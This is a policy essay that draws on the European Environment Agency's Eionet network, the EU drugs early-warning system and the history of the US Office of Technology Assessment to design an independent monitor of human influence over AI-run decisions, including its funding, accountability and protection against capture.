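Eionet has three main parts. Each country has a national focal point, usually an office in its environment agency or ministry, which coordinates what the country sends. Experts from national institutions meet in groups on subjects such as biodiversity or air pollution. The seven current topic centres do technical work for the agency under agreements that last a few years. In 1990 the board had to be unanimous to appoint a topic centre, so one country could block an appointment. A two-thirds majority is now enough.

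The network covers 32 member countries (the EU's 27, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye) and eight cooperating countries, including Moldova and Ukraine. ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute, says the network includes about 3,000 experts in 600 institutions. The agency itself had 350 staff and a budget of €110.1 million in 2025, according to the European Environment Agency's *Consolidated annual activity report 2025* (2026). Core funding made up about €71.4 million of the budget, and the rest paid for particular tasks under separate agreements, mostly with Commission departments.

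The agency started much smaller, with 95 staff in 2002 and about €28 million a year, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)800* (2003). Those figures suggest that a hub can start on a small budget, but they exclude what countries spend on their own monitoring stations, laboratories and experts. A hub for human influence would also depend on spending outside its own budget, and most of the equivalent stations would not exist yet.

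### From a roadside monitor to a European report

Nitrogen dioxide, a gas from vehicle exhausts and boilers, shows how a figure moves through the network. The EU's 2008 air quality directive, which a stricter one from 2024 is now replacing, sets rules for how many monitoring stations each area needs and where to put them. Where levels are high, an area with fewer than 250,000 people needs one station and an area with over six million needs ten.

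The usual instrument converts the gas to nitric oxide, mixes it with ozone and measures the light the reaction gives off. From this it calculates an hourly concentration in micrograms per cubic metre. The directive allows an error of up to 15% near the legal limit and requires valid readings for at least 90% of the year, excluding maintenance time.

Countries report each reading twice. They first send it within hours, mostly unchecked, and the agency uses it in an air quality index that it updates hourly. National technicians later remove readings from faulty or badly calibrated instruments and submit the year's validated series by 30 September of the following year. A reading from January 2025 might therefore not reach the validated data until September 2026. That is soon enough for tracking a trend over ten years but too late for someone with asthma deciding whether to go for a run, which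 is why countries also send the early readings.

The data go into Reportnet, the agency's reporting platform. Automated checks look for problems such as missing station details and impossible values. If a figure looks wrong, the agency can query it, but the country has to correct it.

Analysts then average each station's hourly readings over the year. The old legal limit is 40 micrograms, so a station averaging 43 exceeds it. In its assessments, the agency generally leaves out stations with valid data for less than three quarters of the year, because a station that was broken all winter would make the air look cleaner than it was.

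Most places have no station, so a topic centre fills the gaps with a statistical model. The model uses simulated pollution, altitude and weather to predict the pollution level in each square on a map, then adjusts it towards nearby measurements. Suppose it predicts 18 micrograms for a town without a station. If its predictions for two equally distant stations are 4 and 2 micrograms too low, it might add the average error, 3, and estimate 21. Combining the map with population figures gives an estimate of how many people breathe air with pollution above a given level.

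Indicators like this one feed into the report that the agency publishes every five years. The latest, *Europe's environment 2025*, came out in September 2025 and was the seventh since 1995, according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Environment and Water's *The state of the environment in Europe has deteriorated*. The 2025 report used data from 38 countries, and hundreds of experts and focal points helped to write it.

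Air quality law, not the agency, sets the unit, the limit and the reporting deadline for nitrogen dioxide. Under the agency's own regulation, countries contribute to the network only "as appropriate", and the agency can "encourage" them to measure in the same way. A founding law for a hub on human influence would probably achieve little if it were the only law on the subject.

### Late data and uneven countries

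The agency scores countries every year on whether they deliver data on time and in good condition. For 2025 it assessed 14 sets of data, which it calls data flows, and gave each country 0 to 4 points per flow. A country that has to report all 14 can earn 56 points, so Germany's score of 84% corresponds to 47 points.

The target is an overall average of at least 90%. The European Environment Agency's *Eionet core data flows 2025* gives 88% for EU countries and 85% for the whole network, and the target was missed in 2024 too. The 88% matches the median of Eionet's provisional scores for EU countries. The mean of those scores is about 85%, because a few countries are far below the rest.

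| Country | Provisional score for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Kosovo | 100% |
| Croatia | 95% |
| Germany | 84% |
| Denmark | 82% |
| Czechia | 66% |
| Malta | 63% |
| Iceland | 52% |
| Türkiye | 38% |
| Liechtenstein | 0% |

Money does not explain this well. Croatia scored higher than Germany, while Denmark, which hosts the agency, was below the EU median. Small countries may struggle because a handful of people have to do all the reporting, though two examples, Malta and Liechtenstein, are too few to prove it. Kosovo's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because some countries outside the EU are exempt from certain data flows or have nothing to report on them.

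Austria's score fell from 100% in 2024 to 79% in 2025. The second year included two large reports, on birds and habitats, that countries submit only every six years, and the agency thinks the difficulty of organising such reports partly explains the lower scores. The people who compiled the figures six years earlier may have changed jobs. A short yearly report on human influence would be safer than a thorough one every six years.

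The agency has published these scores since 2005 and considers them an important reason why reporting has improved. I find that plausible, since environment ministers don't want their country to rank last, but there was no comparison group of unscored countries. The scores also cover only delivery, so a country could score well by sending perfect files on time even if its stations were all in its cleanest streets.

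### Measuring without inspectors

The campaign group Transport & Environment (2017) pointed out that many of the agency's databases simply compile what member states submit. The agency cannot make surprise visits to check the submissions. Its founders considered a stronger role, and the 1990 regulation gave governments two years from its entry into force to decide on further tasks, possibly including helping to monitor whether countries followed environmental law. The agency's current role is weaker. It can help with reporting and, if a country asks, advise on that country's monitoring systems or arrange peer reviews by experts.

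The limits of this role came up again in June 2026, when a Finnish board member wanted countries to share their experience of modernising environmental monitoring. The European Environment Agency's *List of Decisions and Guidance* (2026) records that the bureau, a smaller group that prepares the board's meetings, sent the subject to Eionet because the agency "has no direct role in monitoring".

Other institutions partly make up for this. The Commission can take a country to court for breaking air quality limits, and residents sometimes can too. In Brussels, several residents and the environmental law group ClientEarth argued that the authorities had not put monitors in some of the most polluted streets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that national courts could check whether stations were in the right places. It also ruled that a yearly average above the limit at one station was enough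 for a breach, so a government could not comply by averaging the results from several stations.

The agency also has some data that do not depend on governments' reports. It runs the land monitoring service of Copernicus, the EU's earth observation programme, which uses satellites to track forests, farmland and construction. If a country reported that a forest was intact, an analyst could check the report against the images.

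A hub for monitoring human influence could get a similar check by running its own household survey or by testing a small sample of offices itself. Unlike a satellite photographing a forest, it would need permission to enter a ministry. The founding law should therefore give it the right to test a few randomly chosen offices each year, which is a much smaller power than the power to regulate.

### What evaluators found

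The Commission's two most recent evaluations of the agency, from 2018 and 2024, were largely favourable. In its *Management Board Response to the Commission Evaluation of EEA and Eionet*, the EEA Management Board welcomed the 2018 finding that the agency and its network had met their main objectives. The EEA Scientific Committee, which advises the agency, reports that the 2024 evaluation found the work of the agency and its network relevant, effective and valuable to the EU.

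These judgements warrant some caution. The Commission has two seats on the agency's board and had traditionally been the main user of its information, so it was not a fully independent assessor. In the 2024 evaluation, it also had trouble judging whether the agency used its resources efficiently, and the Scientific Committee agreed that the framework for judging this was inadequate. The evaluation covered 2017 to 2021, and by the time it appeared, the committee thought some of its recommendations were redundant.

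The evaluators did find one problem that a new hub would be likely to repeat. The agency's work overlapped with that of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and it was unclear which of them should do what. The agency's founding law has required it to avoid duplicating other bodies' work since 1990. That requirement evidently isn't enough to prevent overlap, because both organisations can have good reasons to study the same thing.

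The agency's influence on policy is harder to establish. In 1997 the political scientist Giandomenico Majone described agencies like this one as regulating by information. They cannot give orders, so they affect what others do only if people trust their figures. But people can ignore figures they trust. In 2025 the agency reported that most of the EU's environmental targets for 2030 were off track or likely to be. The outlook had worsened in three areas and improved in none since the previous edition of the report.

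Those results do not show that the monitoring was useless, because nobody knows how Europe's environment would have fared without it. Only now, after three decades, is the agency trying to measure its influence systematically. In June 2026 the bureau recommended new performance indicators on how far policymakers use the agency's work and how much it features in public debate. From its first report onward, a monitor of human influence could keep a simple record of which findings it published, who had the power to respond and what they did.

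Evaluators also recommended timing the five-yearly report to fit EU elections more closely. The Scientific Committee preferred a digital platform with frequent updates, because officials also need evidence after an election. The case for a fixed date before elections is stronger for a report on human influence over AI-run systems, because voters' own influence is at stake. The law should set the date so that a government expecting bad news cannot move it.

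### An early warning network for new drugs

A report published every five years is too slow to help with a drug that has only recently started killing people. The EU's drugs agency in Lisbon, which covers the drugs market as well as long-term trends in drug use, handles such cases through Reitox, a network of national focal points much like the EEA's. Since 1997 the focal points have also run an early warning system for new psychoactive substances, which are drugs that international drug conventions do not yet control.

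The system starts with a single case, when a police laboratory, customs office or hospital identifies an unfamiliar substance and tells its national focal point. The focal point sends the drugs agency the chemical identity and the circumstances, and the agency notifies the other countries so that their laboratories can look for it. Without the network, deaths from the same substance in five different countries might seem unrelated.

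If a substance seems dangerous, the drugs agency gathers what the countries know and has five weeks to write an initial report. The Commission can then request a formal risk assessment, due within six weeks, after which it can have the substance banned across the EU. The drugs agency only provides the evidence. By the end of 2024 it was monitoring more than 1,000 new substances, 47 of which had first appeared in Europe that year.

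The early warning system would work better than yearly averages for some threats to human influence. Suppose a city lets an AI system sign housing contracts without a human signature. National figures would not change, but a focal point could report it as a new kind of handover, and the hub could ask the other countries whether they had seen anything similar. If eleven had, and the same company had supplied the system each time, the hub would have found within a few weeks a coordination gap that might take years to show up in an average.

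Such an early warning system would be weaker for AI for two reasons. A laboratory can establish that samples from Finland and Portugal contain the same molecule, but officials in the two countries could disagree about whether their housing systems were the same kind of handover. Police can also seize drugs without the dealer's cooperation, whereas a focal point would have to rely on procurement notices, journalists and staff willing to speak up, so it would hear about the openly advertised cases first. I would still include an early warning system because it would cost little and does not need an agreed measure of influence, but a year with few reports would be very weak evidence that few handovers had happened.

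One organisation can do both slow and fast monitoring. EU laws adopted in 2025 gave the EEA new tasks on chemicals, including an early warning system.

### What would count as a monitoring station

The closest equivalent to a monitoring station would be a place where people decide whether to accept an AI system's advice, such as a benefits office, a court or a hospital ward. Monitors could plant errors in the advice and record the share that staff caught. As with air pollution, the hub would need some stations where the problem was probably worst, such as the office with the most automated decisions, and others in ordinary places. If ministries alone chose the sites, they could pick their most careful offices.

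| Part of the network | Air pollution | New drugs | Human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where measurement starts | Monitoring station | Police laboratory, customs office or hospital | Office, court or hospital that uses AI |
| What someone records | Micrograms per cubic metre | Chemical identity | Share of planted errors caught |
| Who sends it to the hub | Environment agency or ministry | Reitox focal point | Perhaps an audit or statistics office |
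| What requires them to | Air quality law | EU drugs law | No equivalent law |

An environment ministry is a reasonable focal point for air pollution because most of the pollution comes from outside the ministry. A technology ministry would often be promoting the use of AI in government, so a national audit office would be a better focal point for monitoring it. Audit offices already examine departments' files and usually report to parliament. They know little about newspapers or personal relationships, though, so a media regulator, a statistics office and university researchers would have to join expert groups, as specialists do in Eionet. The sectoral network that Kasirzadeh recommends for slow risks could be organised this way.

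The lack of a legal duty to report is a bigger obstacle than the choice of focal point. The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to creating one. It requires organisations that use certain high-risk systems to assign people to oversee them and to keep the systems' logs, but not to publish how often those people overrule the system. The European AI Observatory relies on statistics that others already publish, and no one publishes this figure. A hub could begin with organisations that volunteer their figures, though they would not be representative.

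Adding reporting duties to the laws that already govern courts, benefits and health care would be more practical than putting them all in one founding act. Eionet grew in much this way. The agency began tracking countries' reporting in 1999 with nine data flows in 18 countries, and now tracks 23 core data flows in 38.

The hardest part of the EEA's model to copy is its common units of measurement. A microgram is the same in Malta and Norway, and laboratories can check their instruments against the same bottle of gas. The EEA's regulation lists comparing instruments among its joint tasks with the Joint Research Centre. Human review of AI systems is harder to compare. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors in one country and 60% in another, the second country's reviewers may be less careful, or its errors may have been harder to spot.

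A hub could reduce the problem by giving reviewers in every country the same invented cases, with simple rules that did not depend on national law. A few hundred cases would be enough to tell whether one group of reviewers was much more likely to notice mistakes. The cases would serve the same purpose as the bottle of gas, but only for measuring how well reviewers check decisions. They would not measure whether managers let staff act on what they notice, or whether citizens can get a decision reversed. Nobody has yet proposed a common unit that covers all three.

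Without a unit, the hub could not fill gaps by estimating values for unmeasured institutions either. Pollution spreads through the air in ways physicists understand, so a reading in one town is evidence about the next. Finding that staff at a benefits office check every recommendation is very weak evidence about the tax office across the street. The hub should leave unmeasured institutions blank on its map, even though this would make the early editions mostly empty.

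## The accountability and survival of a single monitor

No single government can easily close the European Environment Agency or rewrite its work programme, because 32 countries sit on its board and most decisions need two thirds of the votes. A national observatory of human influence would be easier to control, because one minister might appoint its head, set its budget and choose what it measured. Yet the observatory would have to report on that minister's own government as part of its job.

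### What a monitor should answer for

Rost rates arrangements for overseeing AI using a strict definition of accountability from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Under this definition, outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify its conduct, and that body must be able to impose consequences if the justification fails.

Even a respected institution can be slow to answer to legislators. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee asked to meet Britain's AI Security Institute. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute left the request unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when members would be away. The institute gave evidence on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee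 opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The three-month wait did little harm in this case, but a monitor's founding law could prevent such delays by requiring a yearly hearing.

The law should also limit what the monitor has to answer for. If legislators could dismiss its head over a statistic they disliked, they could use accountability to censor it.

| What happens | Who should demand an explanation | What could follow |
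|---|---|---|
| The yearly report is late or incomplete | A committee of the legislature | A public hearing, then dismissal if it keeps happening |
| A method is faulty | Outside statisticians | A published correction |
| An important kind of influence goes unmeasured | The legislature, after hearing from the public | A law that adds an indicator |
| A sound finding embarrasses the government | Nobody | Nothing |

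### The power to choose indicators

Whoever chooses the indicators can often determine the result without falsifying anything. For example, a department might make 10,000 spending decisions a year, 100 worth £2 million each and the rest worth £1,000 each. In the first year, officials make all the large decisions and 1,900 of the small ones, and AI makes the others. In the second year, officials make 2,460 small decisions but only 40 large ones.

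| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that officials made | 20% | 25% |
| Share of the money that officials allocated | 96% | 39% |

Both measures are accurate. A minister who chose the first could announce that human influence was growing, and a minister who chose neither would have no results to explain.

Dispersed agencies have this power too, but each has only part of it, and an agency that counts money may contradict one that counts decisions. A single monitor needs a substitute for that disagreement. It could publish the indicators it rejected, with its reasons, and recalculate its main results each year using at least one alternative measure.

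### Capture and the usual protections

Capture means an organisation comes to serve the interests it is supposed to watch. A monitor of human influence could be captured by the government, the AI companies that supply its data, or its funders.

The companies' power comes mostly from controlling access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how leading developers largely decide what outside evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges, but tensions over publishing the findings soon followed. An observatory that depended on voluntary agreements, like those of Britain's AI Economics Institute, would be in a similar position.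 Fear of losing access to future data might alone be enough to make it soften its reports.

Companies can also gain influence through the people they hire. Matt Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. In a September 2026 letter to a minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made. An observatory could bar its head from holding such a post, but a broad ban on staff who have worked for AI companies would exclude many of the few people who understand the data.

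The law professor Rachel Barkow argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that preventing capture takes more than protecting an agency's leaders from dismissal. She wrote mainly about regulators that protect the public from well-organised industries. Their designers, she argued, should also consider where an agency's money comes from, where its staff work before and after their time there, and whether it can gather and publish information that wins public support. This suggests that a monitor should have secure appointments, secure funding, legal rights to data and a duty to publish.

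**Funding** is hard to make fully secure. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate who pays for an evaluation from who carries it out, and discuss a common fund that would do this. A levy on AI companies could supply the fund, but if the levy rose and fell with their revenue, the monitor would lose money when its warnings led to restrictions that reduced that revenue. An endowment would avoid this problem, but it would need about $500 million to provide $20 million a year at a 4% return after inflation. That annual budget is within the range Bollinger and colleagues estimated for their international body. Few donors could provide that much for an endowment, and those who could might expect a say in what the monitor studied.

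Data rights should come with a duty to report refusals. Rost points out that when AI companies decline to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to a model, no one has to tell Parliament or the public. A yearly list of who refused what would cost almost nothing and could embarrass ministries as easily as companies.

**A duty to publish** should set a date and not require a minister's approval. It is probably the easiest of the four protections to enforce, because anyone can see whether a report has appeared, but it does not ensure that the report is candid.

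### Who can dismiss the head of an American monitor

For decades, Congress could bar presidents from dismissing the leaders of certain agencies without a reason such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court sharply reduced that power on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and the court held, six to three, that he was entitled to do so. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protections.

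The court reasoned that the commission exercises executive power, which must remain under the president's control, because it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which are now "on precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

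The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the court kept a Fed governor in office while she challenged her dismissal. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*, the majority placed the Fed in a tradition that began with the early national banks, which presidents did not fully control. A new observatory could hardly claim such a tradition.

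Congress could perhaps still protect the head of an observatory that measures and reports but cannot regulate. The court declined to define the limits of executive power, and it cited an earlier case that set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. The observatory's powers might fit that description, but no court has settled the point.

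If the observatory could fine companies for withholding data, its head might become easier to dismiss, because the court also held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. Congress could reduce this risk by leaving compulsory data collection to an existing statistical agency and having the observatory only interpret the data.

Placing the observatory within Congress might protect it better, but the law there is also unsettled. In May 2025 the administration tried to fire Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office in the Library of Congress. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) reports that the justices let her remain while her case continues, without deciding whether a president can remove such officials. Newsday quotes an appeals judge who compared firing Congress's adviser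 over her advice to firing a judge's law clerk. A dissenting judge replied that Perlmutter exercises executive power "in a host of ways". That objection would apply less to an observatory that only published reports. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) reports that a bill intended to clarify the status of legislative agencies was pending.

Congress has other tools, including Senate approval of nominees, a minimum number of members for a board to act, and votes that need support from both parties. Some of these could backfire for a monitor, because a president who disliked its yearly report could leave board seats empty until too few members remained to approve one. It would be safer to give permanent staff the duty to publish and let the board add comments. But staff may be vulnerable too, because the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter*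 may have implications for the job protection of ordinary civil servants.

### How Congress closed its own technology monitor

A monitor that the president doesn't control can still lose its budget. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it early notice of the good and bad effects of new technology, because legislators were tired of relying on experts who worked for the president. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. By March 1995 it had 190 staff and a budget of $21.97 million, and published around 50 works a year, according to the American Institute of Physics' *On the Edge* (1995).

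Congress ended the Office of Technology Assessment's funding later that year. Critics complained that its reports took too long for the legislative timetable, that some were biased and that the office served only a narrow group of members. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* lists duplication as another central criticism, as critics believed that other organisations could do the work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* records that the Senate's Republican Policy Committee thought many of the office's duties "could probably be picked up by the Congressional Research Service".

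These complaints may not have been decisive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* argues that Congress closed the office mainly as a political symbol, after the new Republican majority had promised to shrink government. This is plausible because the House had voted to give the Congressional Research Service $15 million to take over the work, which would have saved only about $7 million a year. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that an attempt to rescue the office failed in the Senate by 54 votes to 45, and negotiators from both houses then agreed to close it.

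Replacing its work took much longer. Congress began directing its audit agency, GAO, to build up technology assessment only in 2002, and GAO produced 16 assessments by 2019. The old office had produced about 750 publications in little more than two decades. That total includes background papers and memoranda, so the comparison overstates the decline, but the decline was still large.

In 2019 GAO created a dedicated unit with 49 analysts and plans for 140. Being part of a much larger agency gave the unit protection but also exposed it to cuts aimed at that agency. In June 2025 a House committee approved a cut of roughly half to GAO's budget. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, an article from the advocacy group Center for Study of Responsive Law, reports that GAO's head warned it would have to "stop all technical assistance". The unit still existed a year later, when the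 National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional commission, published a draft bill to give it a basis in law, described in the commission's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026). The unit is funded but has no law of its own, although Congress never repealed the founding law of the old, now unfunded office whose work it does.

The old office had a balanced board, permanent legal authority and admirers in both parties, but a single budget cut still closed it. Closing it did less damage than closing a monitor of human influence would, because most of its reports were separate studies, not parts of a yearly series. A gap of six or seven years in such a series could never be filled, and it might cover the years in which influence changed most. Critics would also accuse an observatory of duplication from its first day, since much of its data would come from other agencies.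 It would need to show early on which of its findings no other agency could have produced.

The Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* favours both strengthening GAO's technology assessment unit and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, with different specialisms. Two bodies would be harder to close at once, though Congress could again decide that one was a duplicate.

### How ministers narrowed the AI Safety Institute

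Britain's AI Safety Institute kept its staff and funding, but ministers changed its remit. They had set it up in November 2023 without legislation, so they could alter it without legislation too. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised a new team on criminal misuse and closer work with the security services, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

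Ministers presented this as a clarification. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and his written statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), said its priorities were ones the team had "always focused on". In a letter to the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that his department dealt with bias in other ways, including a competition to develop remedies. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the new remit excluded bias and found it unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

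Both accounts could be largely true. If the institute had done little on bias, the change had little effect at first, but it ruled out work the institute might have taken up later. It also left the subject to a department that the government broke up the following year, which can create a coordination gap.

The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to improve public services. Nothing suggests that the agreement affected the institute's tests of Anthropic's models. Still, a government that hopes to benefit from a company's products has more to lose when its own testers find fault with them.

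The institute has since grown, so the change did not threaten its existence. For a monitor of human influence, such survival could be misleading, because the monitor might keep its budget and good reputation even after ministers removed the one indicator that embarrassed them. The British institute was narrowed through a press release, without the public vote that was needed to close the American office. A founding law should therefore list the subjects that the monitor must cover, such as the economy, the state and culture, so that only the legislature could remove one.

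### Whether one body is easier to hold responsible

Supporters of a single monitor can reply that these dangers are at least visible. When an observatory fails, everyone knows whom to question, while ten agencies can each say the missing figure was another's job. The Supreme Court used a similar argument in *Slaughter*, quoting an earlier decision: "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." Experience with official statistics in Britain and the United States provides some support. The British government accepted the Devereux review within two weeks, while recommendations that needed several American agencies to act were mostly not carried out.

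The court's version of the argument, however, applies poorly to a monitor of the state. The court reasons that officials should answer to the president because voters can replace a president who uses them poorly. A monitor that answered to the president would answer to the main subject of its report. Voters could punish a president for dismissing the monitor's head, but they would first have to learn what the next report would have contained.

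The reply is more convincing if the single body answers to the legislature, with a public hearing that ministers cannot cancel. Even then, the reply is a case for making one body responsible for the joint findings, but not for having it do all the work. A small hub could sign the report and name every agency that had failed to send its figures. It would need a legal right to those figures. Otherwise it would be blamed for gaps it could not fill, as might have happened to Britain's central AI risk team.

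### A monitor that depends on what it measures

All these protections rely on people outside the monitor. Judges have to enforce the rules on dismissal and legislators have to defend the budget, which they will do more readily if voters care. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, many of these people would be losing influence. That loss could then weaken the monitor's independence, so its findings would become less reliable as the decline it is meant to detect got worse.

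An independent monitor might give a reassuring report 90% of the time when there has been no serious loss of human influence and 20% of the time when there has. If the chance of a serious loss was 20% before the report, one reassuring report would lower it to about 5%.

Now assume that half of all serious losses also bring the monitor under the government's control, and that a controlled monitor always issues a reassuring report. Such a report then lowers the chance of a serious loss only from 20% to about 14%, while a warning still raises it to 50%. People should therefore be slower to trust good news from such a monitor than bad news.

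Interference with the monitor would also be evidence, so the monitor could keep a public log of every delayed report, abandoned indicator, refused request and unexplained departure. Many entries would have innocent causes. Britain's labour force survey, for example, failed because of poor budgeting. But if indicators about the state kept disappearing while those about the economy continued, readers would have reason to worry.

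Dispersed monitoring does not avoid the problem, because one government usually appoints most of the agencies' heads and proposes their budgets. To suppress every figure, that government would have to interfere in more places, giving people more chances to object. But few people would notice if a transport ministry stopped publishing one table, while the closure of a national observatory would probably make the news.

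Starting early would help under any arrangement, just as being a democracy before it found oil probably helped Norway. A monitor set up while courts and legislatures still work well would have time to build a long data series and for the public to come to expect its reports.

### Rivals, open methods and hosts abroad

Rival private monitors could contradict an official report that seemed too reassuring. New American laws may increase the number of organisations with the skills to do this. In September 2026 California created a designation for independent evaluators of AI, but it does not require companies to hire one. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028, though these will cover only catastrophic risks.

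Combining audits of individual systems would not produce a measure of human influence. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to one version of a system in one use, because the same model may behave differently elsewhere. But they also want each evaluation to record how much authority people have over the decisions. If lawmakers adopted that idea, rival monitors would gain a source of evidence outside the ministries.

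A private rival to the official monitor answers to its own funders and may use the same company data. The founding law could let approved universities analyse the monitor's files on equal terms, so that a rival would not have to bargain with AI companies for access. Universities that depend on government grants may still hesitate to publish bad news about the government, so there is good reason for at least one rival to have foreign or charitable funding.

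**Open methods and data** would let someone else continue the work if the monitor closed. The AI Security Institute has released Inspect, its software for testing models, and Rost notes that the software would survive changes to the institute. He considers this only partial protection, because tools give no one the authority to act on the results. A monitor of human influence could publish its questionnaires, definitions, sampling plans and code. A university could then repeat a household survey within a year of the monitor's closure, but not work that required confidential tax records or entry to a government office.

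Outside review helps only if the reviewers are independent. The European Commission evaluates the European Environment Agency while holding two seats on its board, and a government that chose the reviewers of its own monitor would have an even greater conflict of interest. Foreign statistical offices or a national academy of sciences could choose the reviewers instead. The reviewers should examine abandoned indicators as well as published ones, because a monitor could publish accurate figures and still avoid the subjects that matter.

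**Host bodies in several countries** would make it harder for one government to end the work. Each could keep copies of the others' published data and methods, and if one government blocked a report, partners abroad could release it. But the record of international cooperation on AI testing is not encouraging. Governments agreed on a network of AI safety institutes in May 2024, and Rost reports that it has weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing.

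A treaty would be firmer, but states can leave treaties. Members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty can withdraw with 90 days' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Withdrawal from a monitoring treaty would at least be visible to other countries and the state's own citizens. All the countries might also fail together if competition pushed each of them to hand more decisions to AI. Partners abroad could protect old data much better than they could collect new data, because someone would still have to interview people and test offices inside the country that had withdrawn.
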